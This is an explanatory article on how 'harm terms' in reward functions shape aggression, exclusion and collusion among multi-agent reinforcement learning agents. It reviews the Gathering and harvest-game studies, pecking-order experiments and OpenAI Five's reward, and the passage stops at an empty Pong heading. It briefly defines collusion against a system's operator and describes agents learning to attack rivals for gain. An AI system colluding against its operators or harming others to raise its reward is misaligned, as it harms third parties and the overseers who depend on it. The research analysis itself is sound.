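# Rewarding Agents for Harm: Aggression and Collusion in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

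## What is a harm term, and how does it enter an agent's reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents in one environment, where each agent's actions can change the others' rewards. Researchers use it to build players for video games and to study how cooperation and conflict arise among learners. In much of this work, an agent's reward depends only on how well it does itself. Sometimes, though, the designer adds a harm term, which is a part of the reward that increases when another agent does badly. For instance, the designer might subtract the other agent's score from the agent's own, or award points for each hit and kill.

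A harm term is unremarkable in a combat game, where one side's success is the other side's defeat. It matters more in games where the players could have prospered together, or at least left each other alone.

### Several learners in one game

At any moment the environment is in some state, such as the positions of the players and the remaining apples on a grid. Each agent observes all or part of the state and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule that maps its observations to actions or to probabilities of actions. The environment then moves to a new state and gives each agent a reward, which may be negative. If the new state and the rewards depend on the actions of all the agents together, this setup is called a Markov game.

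An agent learns to maximise the sum of its future rewards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) set γ to 0.99 in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, so a reward of 1 a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 now. Discounting matters for aggression because an attack usually means giving up some reward immediately, while any gain comes later.

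Their agents used a method called Q-learning. Each agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted total it will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. It then keeps correcting the estimate in the light of experience:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state, and α sets the size of the correction. Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. It also takes random actions, constantly at the start of training and a tenth of the time by the end, and through these it can discover attacking without having been directed toward it.

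Leibo and colleagues' agents were independent learners. Each treated the other agents as part of the environment and did not reason about what the others were learning. Many combat agents instead learn through self-play, training against copies or earlier versions of themselves.

To add a harm term, the designer replaces the game reward r in the update with a training reward u that contains the term. The agent then learns to maximise u exactly as it would have learned to maximise r. A harm term might also enter outside the reward. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) shows that, in methods that adjust the policy directly, a term about other agents can go into the coefficient that determines how strongly each action is reinforced, while the reward stays the same.

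### The forms a harm term takes

The plainest form puts a negative weight on the other agent's reward:

u_i = r_i − λ · r_j

The harm weight λ is what agent i gains for each unit that agent j loses. At λ = 0 the agent is an ordinary self-interested learner, and at λ = 0.5 it gains half a point whenever the other loses one. With several others, their average reward takes the place of r_j. Mohamed and colleagues write such objectives as the agent's own reward plus a social term. One of their social terms is a positive weight on the others' average, and reversing its sign gives the harm term. (Social value orientation, a scale from psychology, expresses the same trade-off as an angle.)

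If two players both have λ = 1, their training rewards always add up to zero, whatever the original game. OpenAI used this weight to train agents for the team game Dota 2. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the designers subtracted the average of the enemies' rewards from each hero's reward. Only one team can win at Dota 2, so the teams were already in conflict, and the subtraction only made the smaller rewards along the way consistent with that conflict. In a game with room for mutual gain, the same subtraction would create a conflict.

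A harm term can also be a fixed bonus for a harmful event. *MAgent* (2017) introduced a platform for games with very many agents, including Battle, in which two armies fight on a grid. By default, an agent earns 0.2 for attacking an enemy and 5 for killing one. *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used these values, as did *SCoUT* (2026), a paper on communication in large teams. A fixed bonus does not depend on how much the victim loses. The penalty for dying in Battle is only 0.1, so the killer's immediate gain is fifty times the victim's immediate loss, though the victim also loses any reward it would have earned later. The designer can also vary the bonus by victim. In *Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which pits four groups against one another, a member of group A earned 80 for killing a member of group B, 90 for group C and 100 for group D. The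 preferences were circular, so group B earned the most for killing members of A.

A designer can also reward an agent for shrinking what another has or can do. The target may be a stock of food or health, and an action that removes such resources is a drain, whether the attacker keeps them (theft) or they are simply lost (destruction). It may also be the other's freedom of action. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, built a game character around a quantity called empowerment, which measures in bits how much influence an agent's next few actions can have on what it will perceive. Without chance in the game, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable situations the agent can reach. A player who can reach eight of them within three moves has 3 bits, and a player penned into a corner with two has 1. By default the character picks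 the action that maximises

0.5 · (its own empowerment) − 0.5 · (the player's empowerment) + 0.1 · (its influence on what the player perceives)

where the last part keeps it close enough to interfere. The character works this out by looking ahead and does no learning, but the same quantity could serve as a training reward. Losing options is not the same as losing points. A player locked in a room full of food has few options and perhaps an excellent score. Conversely, a wound may leave a character as mobile as before, and for this reason Guckelsberger and colleagues made a wounded character's actions fail more often, so that damage would register as lost influence.

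These forms also differ in what the designer must know. Subtracting r_j requires access to the victim's reward, which, as Mohamed and colleagues stress, exists in a simulation but rarely outside one. A kill bonus needs only a detector for kills, and an empowerment term needs a model of how the game responds to actions.

A rule written for another purpose can also contain a harm term. Inequity aversion, one of the social terms that Mohamed and colleagues use, is meant to promote fairness. It penalises an agent both for earning more than its peers and for earning less. An agent that has fallen behind can reduce its penalty either by catching up or by lowering the leader's earnings, so the harm term applies whenever the agent is behind. Mohamed and colleagues note that this gives the agent a reason to fire a beam at agents that take more than their share.

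### One attack in numbers

Suppose that an attack costs the attacker c, takes d from the victim and returns a share e of d to the attacker. The attacker's game reward changes by e·d − c. The victim's changes by −d, and subtracting λ times that loss adds λ·d. The attacker's training reward therefore changes by

e·d − c + λ·d

and the attack pays when λ is greater than c/d − e. Take d = 4 and c = 3:

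| Attack | Share returned (e) | Harm weight (λ) | Change in training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, half the loot kept | 0.5 | 0 | 2 − 3 + 0 = −1 |
| Theft, half the loot kept | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 − 3 + 2 = +1 |
| Theft, all the loot kept | 1 | 0 | 4 − 3 + 0 = +1 |
| Destruction | 0 | 0.5 | 0 − 3 + 2 = −1 |
| Destruction | 0 | 1 | 0 − 3 + 4 = +1 |

Theft with half the loot kept raises the training reward once λ passes 0.25. Pure destruction raises it only if λ·d exceeds c, which here means a λ above 0.75. A modest harm weight may therefore produce theft but not pure destruction. Adding players weakens the incentive. If the attacker faces three others and only one of them loses 4, their average falls by 4/3. At λ = 0.5, the half-loot theft then changes the training reward by −1 + 0.67 = −0.33.

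Two rows of the table describe theft with a profit of 1, and an observer could not tell them apart from behaviour alone. The agent that keeps all the loot at λ = 0 is an example of instrumental aggression, because it harms the victim to get something else and is not rewarded for the harm itself. The agent with λ = 0.5 needs the harm term to profit, because its loot is worth less than the cost of attacking. The two agents would behave differently if they could destroy at low cost but keep no loot. With e = 0 and c = 1, the self-interested agent loses 1 by attacking, while the agent with the harm term gains 1.

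Aggression can also be instrumental when the attacker takes nothing from its victim. *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients* (2018) describes a game called Survivor in which agents receive a reward of 5 for food and a penalty of 0.1 for each attack on another agent. When there were 225 agents, they learned to eat without killing each other, but when there were 630, those far from the food learned to kill others, and some formed groups to do it. Killing was useful despite the penalty, presumably because it reduced competition for food.

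An agent can have the ability to harm others without being rewarded for it. In Leibo and colleagues' Gathering game, players have a beam that removes a rival for a while, but they receive no reward for using it. The ability to harm is part of the game's rules, while λ is part of the training reward, so a designer can change either without changing the other.

A harm weight is different from spite, which *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) defines as a preference, at least under some conditions, for frustrating others' preferences for its own sake. Under this definition, an agent that punishes to deter is not spiteful, but one that values the suffering of wrongdoers for its own sake is. The harm weight describes what the designer rewards, so it would be a mistake to infer from it what the agent wants.

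### Worse off than what?

The calculation took the victim's loss d as given, but a loss has to be measured against a baseline. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare the victim's outcome with the one that would have followed had the agent taken some default action, often doing nothing. (Their λ, unlike the one used here, measures aversion to harm, so it is negative for an agent that seeks harm.) Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a normal level, which they call the default utility. By their definition, an action harms someone only if it causes an outcome that is both below this level and worse than one an alternative action could have brought about.

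Richens and colleagues describe a thief who steals half of somebody's lottery winnings, and the two baselines give different answers about whether this is harm. If the baseline is what would have happened had the thief done nothing, the harm is large, because the victim would have had twice as much. If it is a normal level set at the victim's ordinary wealth, there is no harm, because half a jackpot is still far above that. One can instead set the normal level at the full jackpot. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as a merit of their definition, but Richens and colleagues object that in some cases the only way to choose the level is to pick whichever one gives the desired answer. The choice matters for a harm term because an agent rewarded for pushing others below a fixed level would get no reward for robbing a rich agent until the victim fell below that level.

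The disagreement can also go in the opposite direction. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern describe a restaurant guest whose bill is $100. A 20% tip is customary, but the guest has only $5 in cash and leaves $1. They count the missing $4 as harm to the waiter, whereas a comparison with a guest who does nothing would count the $1 as a benefit.

Comparing an action with inaction can miss harm when there is more than one attacker, which is common in multi-agent games. Suppose Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs a moment before Eve would have. Bob would have lost the clubs even if Alice had done nothing, so by this comparison, Alice did him no harm. Richens and colleagues solve this by holding Eve's behaviour fixed, so that only the direct effect of Alice's action counts, but someone then has to decide which effects to leave out.

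The formula u_i = r_i − λ·r_j has no baseline, so it rewards the agent for the other's low score even when bad luck was the cause. Learning still introduces a comparison because, as Mohamed and colleagues point out, a quantity that does not depend on the agent's action drops out of the expected policy update. The agent is therefore shaped by the difference its actions make to the victim, compared with the other actions it could have taken. This is much closer to the baseline of Richens and colleagues than to a normal level.

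Some reward designs explicitly compare outcomes with and without the agent. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) describes the difference reward, which is the team's result minus the result the team would have had if the agent had not acted. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) presents a mechanism that calculates the others' welfare with and without the agent and charges the agent the difference. A harm term instead rewards the agent for the losses to others that this mechanism would charge it for.

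### Chicken, Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma

In a zero-sum game the players' rewards always add up to zero. In a mixed-motive game their interests partly agree and partly conflict, so a harm term can destroy something of value. Three small games are the standard models of mixed-motive games. Each player either cooperates or defects. The payoffs are R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T (temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, and S (sucker) for cooperating with a defector. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

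| | Both cooperate (R, R) | Only column defects (S, T) | Only row defects (T, S) | Both defect (P, P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Stag Hunt | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In all three games, mutual cooperation beats mutual defection, but players still have a reason to defect. Leibo and colleagues call the reason greed when T is greater than R and fear when P is greater than S. Chicken has only greed, because a player gains by defecting against a cooperator but gets the worst payoff if both defect. The Stag Hunt has only fear, because a player who is sure the other will cooperate has no reason to defect. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both, so defecting is better whatever the other player does.

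None of these payoffs contains a harm term, although defecting against a cooperator always hurts the cooperator. In the Stag Hunt, defecting against a cooperative partner lowers a player's own payoff from 4 to 3 and the partner's from 4 to 0. With a harm term of weight λ added, defecting would change the player's training reward by −1 + 4λ, as in the half-loot theft. If λ is above 0.25, the player has a reason to defect even when it is sure its partner will cooperate.

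In a Markov game, cooperation and defection are properties of whole policies rather than single actions, and a policy can have either to a greater or lesser degree. Leibo and colleagues sort policies by a measure such as how often an agent attacks, play the peaceful and aggressive ones against each other, and enter the average results in a table like the one above. If the entries satisfy the inequalities of a social dilemma, the Markov game counts as a sequential social dilemma.

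Collusion is two or more agents acting for their joint benefit at the expense of a third party, which may be another agent, a customer or the operator of the system. The definition does not require messages or an explicit agreement, so even independent learners can in principle collude.

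## Do agents become aggressive when harming others earns them nothing?

To know what a harm term adds, we first need to know how agents behave without it. Agents with a harm weight of zero earn nothing for harming each other, but in several games they still learn to attack, mostly when removing a rival leaves them more of something else, such as food.

### Fighting over apples

In Gathering, two players walk around a grid and collect apples worth 1 point each. An apple grows back a fixed number of steps after a player takes it. Each player can also fire a beam straight ahead, and a player hit twice disappears from the game for a set time. Leibo and colleagues point out that neither player gains or loses points from a hit, so competition for the apples is the only possible motive for firing.

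They measured aggression by the beam-use rate, the number of times an agent fires divided by the time both agents are in play. Without the division, an agent that kept its rival out of the game for long periods would look peaceful, because it would have nobody to fire at. They varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a removed player stayed away, and trained the agents for 40 million steps.

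Agents fired their beams more often when apples were scarcer or removal lasted longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When further training changed the firing rate, it almost always raised it.

The calculation for a single attack helps explain both effects. At λ = 0, an attack increases the attacker's reward when e·d is greater than c. Here d is the number of apples the victim would have collected during its removal, so a longer removal raises d, and c is the number of apples the attacker misses while it chases and aims. The share e of the victim's missed apples that the attacker eats depends on scarcity. If there are few apples, the attacker can eat nearly everything its victim leaves behind, and e is close to 1. If apples grow back faster than one player can collect them, the attacker was already eating as fast as it could, so e is close to 0 and the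 attack gains it almost nothing.

Most of the social dilemmas that Leibo and colleagues found in Gathering were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Both the chance to have all the apples (greed) and the prospect of facing an aggressive rival (fear) gave players a reason to be aggressive. Two aggressive players tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never gets.

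### Are smarter agents more aggressive?

In the same study, agents that discounted the future less were more aggressive. For example, suppose that an agent collects an apple every ten steps when it shares the field and every five steps when it is alone. Hitting the rival takes 5 steps, during which the attacker collects nothing, and the rival then stays away for 25 steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, the attacker loses 0.49 discounted apples during the attack and gains 2.11 afterward. At 0.8, it loses 0.34 and gains only 0.16, so an impatient agent does better to leave its rival alone. In the study, however, even patient agents did not learn to attack when apples were very plentiful.

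However, agents were less aggressive when they learned from a larger store of their recent experience. Leibo and colleagues compared stores of 100,000 and 1 million steps. They suggest this is because extra experience of a rival helps an agent dodge the beam more than it helps the agent aim.

The press focused on the finding that agents with larger neural networks fired more often. In *Google's AI got "highly aggressive" when competition got stressful*, Quartz wrote that more intelligent networks turn aggressive sooner where aggression is beneficial. SiliconANGLE (2017) concluded that "a smarter AI was more likely to be aggressive", although it also described a second game with a different result.

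That game was Wolfpack, in which two wolves chase a prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, and the reward is larger if both wolves are that close. The wolves get no reward for harming each other. The uncooperative choice is to hunt alone, which leaves the other wolf with nothing. Agents with larger networks hunted alone *less* often.

Leibo and colleagues explain the difference by what is hard to learn in each game. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples while mostly ignoring the other player, but attacking is harder because it has to track a moving target and aim. In Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than chasing the prey alone because it requires coordination. Larger networks made the harder behaviour more common in both games, so agents became more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. In both games, patience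 made agents less cooperative, and a larger store of experience made them more cooperative.

*Understanding Agent Cooperation*, DeepMind's own summary, reported both results and drew the same conclusion, that a greater capacity for complex strategies can lead to more cooperation or to less. "Smarter" also overstates what these agents could do. Their default networks had two hidden layers of 32 units each, and Leibo said in New Equipment Digest's *Google DeepMind Researches Why Robots Kill or Cooperate* (2017) that the agents had no short-term memory and could not infer what the other agent intended. More cooperative agents are not necessarily gentler either, since the wolves in Wolfpack cooperate to catch a third player, which the game rewards them for doing.

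The agents could fire a beam in every version of Gathering, but they used it much more in some versions than in others. Some readers still thought the experiment showed nothing. Loukides (2017), in *Artificial intelligence*, argued that nobody should be surprised when an AI shoots to win a game that allows shooting, and he advised against giving AIs guns. He is right that the agents needed no hostility, only a beam and a reason to use it. But the experiment also shows when shooting benefits an agent and which agents learn to do it, and we couldn't infer either from the fact that the rules allow shooting.

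### When the apples can run out

In Gathering the apples always grow back. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, studied a game in which they may not. The chance that an apple appears on an empty spot depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
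| 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% |
| More than 4 | 10% |

If the agents strip a patch bare, it stays bare until the episode ends. Each agent keeps the apples it picks, but slower regrowth hurts the whole group, so each has a reason to pick too many. Agents also have a beam that removes its target for 25 steps. As in Gathering, a hit gives the attacker no reward and the victim no penalty, apart from the apples each misses.

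Training went through three phases. At first the agents moved at random and apples were plentiful. The agents found no benefit in the beam and quickly learned not to use it. After about 900 episodes, they picked apples so efficiently that they emptied the field about halfway through each episode. At the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random. From about episode 1,500, they learned that removing a rival when apples were scarce left more for themselves. They then began to fire even when apples were less scarce. As the fighting spread, the harvest recovered and slightly surpassed its original level.

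Fighting helped because it kept some agents out of the game, so fewer were picking at any moment and the apples had time to grow back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents frequently exhausted the apples before the episode ended. Consistent with this, *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) found that in a similar harvest game, groups of two to four agents maintained good outcomes in all five training runs, but larger groups were tempted to over-harvest.

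Not all later papers give this explanation. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach et al., 2026) describes agents in the final phase as learning to balance immediate reward against preserving the resource. *Gossip Agents* (2026) attributes the recovery to the exclusion of competitors rather than to voluntary restraint. The experiment without the beam favours exclusion as the explanation, since agents that had learned restraint for its own sake should not have needed a beam.

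Agents showed some restraint in harvesting, but it depended on keeping others out. In one experiment, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. That agent took over a small territory, drove the others out and harvested it sustainably, while the other eleven depleted most of the remaining map. The armed agent collected more apples than they did, despite moving less. An agent with a patch to itself suffers the whole loss from over-picking, so it has a reason to leave some apples to regrow.

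Exclusion also produced inequality. Perolat and colleagues built maps with four regions and gave all twelve agents the beam. When walls left each region with a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard an entrance could take most of the apples for a long time. The first to learn had no such advantage on maps with extra entrances or no walls. The advantage eventually faded on a single-entrance map with equally rich regions, but the other agents never caught up on one with a richer region.

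Some fighting helped the group, but the agents had a reason to fight more than was good for the group. Late in training, an agent with a policy of firing always did better than one without, no matter how many others fired. The stable outcome was therefore for every agent to fire, even though the group's total harvest was highest when seven agents did not fire.

It is unclear how reliably this recovery happens. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the harvest game in a faster test suite, including a version with rooms that an agent can defend by zapping intruders. Agents trained on their own rewards scored 67 to 71 across three versions, while agents that shared a common reward scored 338 to 420. The self-interested agents left only one or two apples on the map, which looks like the second phase of the earlier study, not the third. However, the learning method and the maps were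 different. The suite also measures behaviour in this game by the number of apples left, not by how often agents fired, so the low scores do not prove that the agents were peaceful. They do show that giving selfish agents a beam does not guarantee a recovery.

Language models have done no better at preserving the apples. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in a harvest game with hidden rules, with each team made up of five copies of the same model. Every team eventually exhausted the resource.

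### Pecking orders

The agents in the harvest game fight over territory. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied confrontation without territory. They randomly paired agents from a population of six to play one round of Chicken. Each agent could play hawk (aggressive) or dove (yielding), and it knew only which opponent it was facing. A hawk that met a dove received 5, and the dove received −2. Two doves received 0 each, and two hawks received −10 each. The reward had no term for harming others, so a hawk that met a dove was rewarded for winning the contest, and the dove's loss was a side effect.

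Rachum and colleagues trained 300 populations. In nearly every pair of agents, one learned to play hawk and the other dove, and these relationships formed a pecking order. The populations reached 248 distinct hierarchies, and only 17 of these contained a cycle, in which A dominates B, B dominates C, and C dominates A.

Six agents form 15 pairs, and either member of a pair can be dominant, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible hierarchies. Only 720 of them rank all six agents in a single order. If dominance in each pair were equally likely to go either way, about 98% of hierarchies would contain a cycle. Something must therefore link an agent's relationships with different opponents. One plausible link is that each agent uses a single network against all opponents, so learning to play hawk against one makes it more likely to play hawk against the next. Animals show a similar "winner effect",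 in which winning one contest makes an animal more likely to win the next.

Which agent ends up on top, however, seems to be random. Three hundred random draws from the 720 possible linear rankings would give about 245 different ones, close to the number the populations produced.

A settled hierarchy prevents costly fights because each agent knows in advance who will yield. Suppose instead that the agents could not recognise one another and all played hawk with the same probability p. This is stable only if hawk and dove pay equally well:

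5(1 − p) − 10p = −2p

which gives p = 5/13, or about 38%. Two hawks would then meet in 15% of encounters, and the average payoff would be −0.77. In a settled hierarchy two hawks never meet, and the average payoff rises to 1.5. Rachum and colleagues tested the role of recognition by replacing the opponent's identity with a random one some of the time. The more often they did this, the weaker the dominance relationships became.

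The benefits depend on rank, however. In a straight-line hierarchy the average payoffs are:

| Opponents that yield to the agent | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | −0.6 |
| 0 | −2.0 |

The agent at the bottom does worse than the −0.77 it could expect if agents could not recognise one another. It cannot escape this position on its own, because if it plays hawk against an opponent that always plays hawk, it loses 10 points instead of 2. The dominant agents thus enforce the hierarchy, even though they play hawk only to collect 5 points.

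The hierarchy can also outlast most of its members. When Rachum and colleagues placed two trained agents among four untrained ones, the newcomers reproduced a median of 80% of the relationships between the agents they replaced, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

Fixed roles can arise even in a game designed to teach agents to avoid each other. Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, had two agents cross a grid to reach opposite sides. They rewarded each agent for arriving, penalised it slightly for every step, and penalised it heavily for a collision. The agent that first found the reward learned to go straight (the hawk), and the other learned to step aside or wait (the dove).

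The agent that goes straight in Reddi and Vinnicombe's account is a hawk only in a loose sense. It takes the better role, but the agent that gives way loses a little time and gets the same reward as it would if both had given way. In Rachum and colleagues' game, a hawk does harm a dove, which gets −2 against a hawk and 0 against another dove.

### Harm without a weapon

Loukides's advice not to give AIs guns assumes that the designer knows which actions can do harm. In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Garbus and Pollack (2023) built a game with no attack action. Four agents can move, stand still, pick up food and put it down. The two kinds of food, fruits and greens, grow on opposite sides of the map. An agent earns 1 point for each step in which it eats both kinds, but only 0.1 if it has just one. At night it loses points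 unless it stays near a campfire in the middle of the map.

After long training, agents in most runs learned to forage one kind of food during the day and trade it for the other at night. Two partners would stand a cell apart, each put down half a unit of food, and swap places. The distance protected each from being cheated by the other. When Garbus and Pollack made one partner try to take food without giving any, the other always retrieved its own offer in time. The pairs were less protected against outsiders, and the researchers intercepted food from seven of the eight pairs they tested.

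A different arrangement appeared in one of the five main runs. A pink agent had greens to trade, and a blue and an orange agent both had fruit. Each night pink dropped some greens away from blue, orange went to collect them, and pink and blue traded undisturbed. Garbus and Pollack then took control of pink and left no greens for orange. Orange then moved into the cells pink and blue needed for trading, and when blue put down a fruit, orange moved onto it. Similar behaviour appeared in three of ten later runs with unequal amounts of food.

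Garbus and Pollack compare this to tolerated theft, a term from the study of food sharing in animals and early humans. An individual with plenty of food may let others take some because it would lose more by defending the food than by giving it up. In their game, defending the food would mean losing a trade. They estimate that an agent gains about 4.5 points from a swap and loses about 0.5 by giving away half a unit of food, so pink benefits from giving orange food to stay away.

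Orange gets no reward for spoiling the trade, and it may not be trying to. An agent that had merely learned to go where others put down food would also get in the way, and pink would still benefit from luring it elsewhere. The test shows that orange behaves differently when there is no gift, but not whether it is making a threat or looking for food. Either way, orange can disrupt a valuable trade just by walking and picking things up, so removing weapons from a game does not remove every way of doing harm.

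### What does firing the beam mean?

Researchers often call beam use "aggression", but agents also fire for other reasons, such as exploration. Gathering has eight actions, so an agent acting at random fires on average once every eight steps. At the end of training, a tenth of its actions are still random, which would produce about a dozen shots in a 1,000-step episode. In the harvest game, the earliest shots were exploratory, and they became rarer as soon as the agents started to learn.

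An agent might also fire in self-defence, to remove a rival before the rival removes it. The beam-use rate does not distinguish this from an unprovoked attack, and both motives are present in Gathering. Disarming the rivals is one way to separate them. Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents, and that agent still used it. It may have been defending a territory, but it was not defending itself, because no other agent could fire at it.

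Punishment is harder to identify. Leibo and colleagues' agents had no short-term memory, so they could hardly retaliate for something no longer in view. But an action can work as punishment even if the agent does not choose it for that purpose. In Rachum and colleagues' game, a dominant agent plays hawk against its subordinates whether or not they yield. Only a subordinate that refuses to yield incurs the penalty of 10, so subordinates learn to yield.

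Measured aggression can also rise while the damage falls. Rachum and colleagues define aggressiveness as the share of rounds in which an agent plays hawk. The average is 50% in a settled hierarchy, where one member of every pair plays hawk, but would be 38% among agents that could not recognise each other. By this measure the hierarchy makes the population more aggressive, although it eliminates the fights in which both sides lose 10.

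Perolat and colleagues instead measured peace by how much time agents spent in the game and not in a time-out. This measure captures the effect of shots that hit and ignores those that miss, but it can overlook a successful threat. If the other agents learned to stay away from a guarded patch, the agent guarding it would rarely need to fire, and the game would look peaceful even though the others were still shut out.

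A better test of motive is whether agents still attack when doing so gains them no extra apples. When there are more apples than one player can eat, only an agent with a harm term in its reward benefits when its rival collects fewer. If agents still fired more than exploration and self-defence can explain, that would be much stronger evidence of a reward for harm than any amount of firing when apples are scarce.

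## How does rewarding agents for others' losses change what they learn?

Agents with no harm term attacked mostly when removing a rival left more apples for themselves. With a harm term, an attack can increase an agent's reward even if it leaves the agent with fewer points, and an agent may abandon a partnership that would have earned it more points. The minimum λ for these effects depends on the game, and we can calculate it exactly for games as small as Chicken and the Stag Hunt.

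### How large a harm weight ends cooperation?

Suppose both players are trained on u_i = r_i − λ·r_j. Taking the payoffs given earlier and subtracting λ times the column player's payoff in each cell gives the row player's training reward:

| Outcome | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 − 3λ | 4 − 4λ |
| Only row defects | 4 − λ | 3 |
| Only column defects | 1 − 4λ | −3λ |
| Both defect | 0 | 1 − λ |

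In Chicken, defecting against a cooperator is better at any λ ≥ 0, because 4 − λ is more than 3 − 3λ. Self-interested players sometimes cooperate only because they might meet a defector, in which case yielding earns 1 and a collision earns 0. But yielding also gives the other player 4, so its value is 1 − 4λ. When λ exceeds 1/4, that value is below 0 and the player prefers the collision.

In the Stag Hunt, defecting against a defector is already better, and as we saw earlier, a λ above 1/4 makes it better against a cooperator too. Above this threshold, then, defection is the best choice in both games whatever the other player does. The thresholds coincide because the two games offer the same trade, in which a player gives up 1 point to take 4 from the other. This is an attack with no loot, and such an attack pays when λ is greater than c/d. (The Prisoner's Dilemma has no threshold, since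 defecting is already better at λ = 0.)

Smaller weights matter too. A Stag Hunt player should cooperate only if it thinks its partner will do so with a probability of at least

(1 + 2λ) / (2 − 2λ)

This is 50% at λ = 0, 67% at λ = 0.1 and 88% at λ = 0.2. In Chicken, the same expression gives how often players defect in the equilibrium where both choose at random. In Stag Hunt, a self-interested player whose partner cooperates half the time does equally well with either action, but a player with any positive λ does better by defecting. Even a small harm weight could therefore push two learners that begin by trying actions at random toward the worse outcome.

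If both players have a λ between 1/4 and 1, Chicken and the Stag Hunt effectively become Prisoner's Dilemmas. Each player still prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection but defects anyway. Two Stag Hunt players then get a game reward of 1 each instead of the 4 each they could have had by cooperating, and two Chicken players get 0.

The results are different if only one player has the harm term. In Chicken, that player always defects, and a self-interested opponent that learns this does best to yield. The aggressor then gets a game reward of 4, more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation. In the Stag Hunt, the opponent's best reply is to defect as well, so the aggressor gets 1 instead of 4. Whether a harm term reduces an agent's own game reward therefore depends on whether its opponents yield.

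### When the harm weight reaches 1

Adding up the two players' training rewards shows what happens to anything they could gain together:

u_1 + u_2 = (r_1 − λ·r_2) + (r_2 − λ·r_1) = (1 − λ)·(r_1 + r_2)

At λ = 0.5, a joint gain of 6 points adds only 3 to the players' combined reward. At λ = 1 it adds nothing, so any two-player game becomes zero-sum. Chicken and the Stag Hunt become the same game, in which a lone defector gets 3, a lone cooperator gets −3, and both players get 0 if they make the same choice. In Chicken, peace gives each player 3 points and a collision gives 0, but at λ = 1 the players are indifferent between them because neither puts one player ahead. Above 1, a joint gain lowers the combined reward. At λ = 2, both Chicken players would value peace at −3 and the collision at 0, so both would prefer the collision.

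(With more than two agents and the others' average in place of r_j, the total is still multiplied by 1 − λ. At λ = 1, however, some of the agents can still gain together at the expense of the rest.)

OpenAI wanted this loss of common interest when it trained its Dota 2 team, OpenAI Five. OpenAI (2018) explained that it subtracted the other team's average reward to prevent the agents "from finding positive-sum situations". Both teams can benefit at once from some of the smaller achievements that the designers rewarded, such as collecting gold and experience points. In self-play, the same network usually controls both sides. Without the subtraction, if the two teams collected gold without fighting, the network would learn from both sides' play that avoiding fights brings reward.

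*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* rewards a hero 0.006 per unit of gold and subtracts the enemy team's average reward from each hero's. Suppose every hero on both teams collects 500 gold undisturbed. Each hero would earn 3 without the subtraction but earns 0 with it, so the teams gain nothing by leaving each other alone. If one team instead stops a single enemy hero from collecting its 500 gold, the enemy team's average falls by 0.6, and every hero on the obstructing team gains 0.6.

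Agents also learn to defend because of the subtraction. Each hero earns 2.25 when its team destroys one of the enemy's first-tier towers. The list contains no penalty for losing a tower, but the subtraction takes 2.25 from each hero on the team that lost it.

The harm term comes from subtracting the opposing team's average reward. A hero that dies loses 1, which lowers its team's average by 0.2, so each of its five opponents gains 0.2. The list itself has an entry of −0.6 for killing an enemy hero. The designers used this entry to reduce the total reward for a kill, which already brings a lot of gold and experience, though it can easily be mistaken for a penalty for violence.

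OpenAI Five later beat the world champions, but we can't tell from this how much the subtraction contributed. The designers acknowledge that they set many details without full ablations, which are tests that retrain a system with one part removed. They did train one version whose reward depended only on whether it won or lost. It learned less efficiently but still learned to coordinate fights, mostly near the end of the game. In a game with a single winner, agents can therefore learn to fight without any reward for the smaller losses they inflict.

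### Turning the weight up in Pong

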